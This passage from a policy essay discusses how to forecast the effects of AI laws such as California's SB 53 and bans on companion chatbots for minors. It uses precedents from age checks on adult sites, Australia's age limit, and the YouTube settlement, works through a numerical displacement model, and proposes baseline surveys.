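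Supporters predict that these duties will make AI safer. Counting published safety frameworks would not be a good test of this, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one before SB 53 passed. Counts of incident reports would also be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more incidents or more willingness among companies to report them.

### The closest precedents

| AI rule | Closest precedent | What happened there | Main difference |
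|---|---|---|---|
| Age limits on companion chatbots | Australian limit and US adult-site checks | Most people kept using the same or similar services | A general chatbot can do much of what a companion app does |
| Safer design for minors | UK code | Large platforms changed default settings, but nobody measured whether children were safer | A chatbot's behaviour varies from one conversation to the next |
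| Safety frameworks and incident reports | UK code | Companies changed their products, but other pressures also contributed | The harms may be rare and severe |
| Rules that reduce what a developer can earn | YouTube settlement | Producers cut output, and small ones suffered most | SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million |

For chatbot limits, the nearest equivalent of XVideos is a small site running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. A regulator can fine or block such a site, as Ofcom has done with pornography sites, but it cannot recall the model, so other people can soon open another site with it. A teenager with a good computer could also run a model at home, where no company could check her age.

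General chatbots may matter more. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 40 percent of American children aged 9 to 17 named ChatGPT as the AI they used most often. A 15-year-old who loses a character on a companion app can ask a general chatbot to play the same character. Whether a ban ends that conversation or moves it to another chatbot depends on how the law defines a companion. SB 1119's approach of checking every user's age or protecting everyone may reduce displacement, but it makes over-blocking more likely, since an adult who refuses an age check could get a chatbot designed for children.

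The developer laws resemble their precedents less closely. Johnson and colleagues could compare thousands of YouTube channels, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If one of five developers delays a product after a law takes effect, the cause could be legal review or a failed training run. Five companies are too few for researchers to average out the effects of unrelated causes.

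AI products also change faster than researchers can evaluate the laws that govern them. A children's video from 2019 is much like one from 2020, but a chatbot may run on a new model every few months. If a chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers a year after a law begins, the improvement may come from a new model rather than the law. Testing the old and new versions with the same questions would show how much had changed, though not why.

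The biggest difference between forecasts about AI regulation and those about child-safety laws is that some AI forecasts concern rare, severe harms. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic incident is 2 percent a year without a law and 1 percent a year with it. The chance of ten years without an incident would then be 82 percent without the law (0.98¹⁰) and 90 percent with it (0.99¹⁰). Ten such years would be very weak evidence that the law worked, and also weak evidence that the risk had never existed. At these rates, it would take about 227 years without an incident to raise the odds that the yearly risk is 1 percent rather than 2 percent tenfold.

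Forecasters who care about rare, severe harms have to predict something more frequent, such as how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards or how quickly a company reports a near miss. Those measures are useful only if they are connected to the severe harms, and forecasters have to predict that connection too.

The earlier record also gives little reason to dismiss warnings about AI. Critics who predicted that children's videos would disappear were wrong, but they were predicting how an industry would adapt to a rule. People who predict a severe AI accident are describing what would happen if nobody makes a good rule.

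### A worked forecast for a chatbot ban

If a US law banned under-18s from companion chatbots, how much less time would 13- to 17-year-olds spend in companion conversations a year later, as a percentage of the time they would have spent without the ban? If a teenager moves the same kind of conversation to ChatGPT, that counts as displacement, not as a reduction.

Three things determine the answer:

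- c, the share of use on services that try to block minors
- e, the share of that use which continues through evasion
- d, the share of the remainder that moves to other services

The share that ends is then:

c × (1 − e) × (1 − d)

The American adult-site data provide a starting point for forecasts about AI regulation. About half of viewing was on sites that complied with the laws. Users kept up to 60 percent of that viewing by evading the restrictions, and half of the rest moved to other sites. Total viewing may therefore have fallen by as little as 10 percent (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10).

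Each number needs adjusting for chatbots. Large AI companies have more to lose than XVideos did in the American states, so c could be higher than half. In the UK, 74 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had checks or had blocked British visitors about a year after enforcement began, although that is a share of sites, not of use. Evasion depends on the kind of check. A typed birth date would stop few teenagers, but a face scan or identity document would stop more. Displacement could be lower than on adult sites because a teenager may be attached to a particular character, or higher because other services can imitate that character.

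| Scenario | Use on services that block minors (c) | Kept through evasion (e) | Share of the rest that moves (d) | Use that ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement, typed birth dates | 40% | 70% | 60% | 5% |
| Moderate enforcement | 70% | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| Strict enforcement, including of general chatbots | 90% | 30% | 35% | 41% |

The weak scenario is close to what happened in Australia. Three months after the limit took effect there, about 6 percent of children who previously had accounts had lost them all and stopped using the platforms. The strict scenario has no good precedent, so it should have a lower probability than the others.

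As an illustration, a forecaster might give an 80 percent chance that between 4 and 40 percent of use will have ended. She could divide that up as follows:

| Share of use that ends within a year | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 35% |
| 10% to 30% | 45% |
| More than 30% | 20% |

These probabilities are judgements, not the output of a statistical model. They are better than a warning that "most teenagers will get round it", because their accuracy can be measured with the Brier score. They are also easy to revise. Suppose the forecaster gives strict enforcement a 40 percent chance, and thinks a fall of more than 30 percent has a 45 percent chance if enforcement is strict and a 5 percent chance if it is not. Her overall figure is 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.21, or about 20 percent. If the regulator has taken no action after six months, she should lower her estimate of the chance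 of strict enforcement, which moves the overall figure towards 5 percent, and keep the other two estimates the same.

The hardest thing to measure would be what teenagers would have done without the law. If companion use would otherwise have doubled in a year, the moderate scenario would leave it 65 percent higher than before the ban (2 × 0.825 = 1.65). Opponents would call the law a failure, although it had prevented nearly a fifth of the use that would have occurred. Conversely, if companion apps went out of fashion, supporters could credit the ban with a fall that was already under way.

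The forecast does not cover whether ending this use would help anyone. In the Common Sense Media survey, 37 percent of the children who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Lonely children were more likely to do so, but this could mean either that AI makes children lonelier or that lonely children turn to AI. A fall in use might therefore reduce dependence for some teenagers and remove comfort for others.

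### What forecasters and lawmakers could do before a law starts

A forecast about an AI law should include at least the measure, the date, the comparison group, the assumption about compliance and a probability. Anand's worry about less careful platforms could have been written as "If Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s, there is a 60 percent chance that, a year later, at least a fifth of the teenagers who lost it will be weekly users of a companion service with no effective age check." The comparison group could be 18- and 19-year-olds who used Character.AI before the change and kept access to open-ended chat.

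Supporters should also state the benefits they predict in measurable terms. They could replace "children will be safer" with a forecast that the share of chatbot users aged 13 to 17 who report inappropriate content will fall by a quarter relative to the share in states without the law. In the Common Sense Media survey, 17 percent of users aged 9 to 17 reported that a chatbot had said or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age.

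Legislators can make forecasts about AI regulation testable by funding a baseline survey before a law takes effect. Existing surveys help but have limitations. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that 72 percent of American teenagers had used AI for companionship, but the survey's definition of a companion could include general tools such as ChatGPT. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* says the organisation supports banning these products for minors, so a government might also want data from a source with no position on the law. Pew Research Center (2026) has also studied how teenagers use chatbots.

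Common Sense Media's newer survey took place in March 2026, after Character.AI's limits but before California and New York passed their stricter laws. It could therefore serve as a baseline for national trends, and the organisation plans to repeat it with new groups of children. But it is too small to measure the effect of a state law. With about 1,030 children who use AI in each round, a comparison of two rounds could reliably detect a change of about 6 percentage points in the share who discuss their feelings with AI. About 120 of those children would live in California, where a change would have to be about 17 points to be reliably detected.

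A better baseline would:

- Follow the same teenagers for at least two years, including some just over the age limit and some in places without the law.
- Ask about named services and kinds of conversation, because a child may not think of ChatGPT as a companion.
- Include enough heavy users to study separately, since they stand to gain or lose the most.
- Recruit some teenagers without going through their parents, with suitable safeguards, to reach those who hide their use.

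Data collection should begin before companies respond to the law, and preferably before they know its final terms. YouTube's creators, for example, responded before their new rules started.

Survey answers are not enough, so lawmakers could also require companies to give data to independent researchers. The data would need clear definitions, because a count of accounts, such as the 4.7 million that platforms closed in Australia, is not a count of people. For chatbots, useful figures would include how many separate people failed an age check, how many successfully appealed, and how much time known minors spent in open-ended chats before and after a change. For frontier developers, a common definition of a reportable incident would make reports comparable between companies and years.

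If California, New York and other states begin enforcing similar chatbot rules at different times, researchers can compare them, as they did with states that required age checks on adult sites. A national ban that starts everywhere on the same day would prevent that comparison. Congress could preserve some of it by phasing in the ban by state, although children in the later states would wait longer for any benefit.
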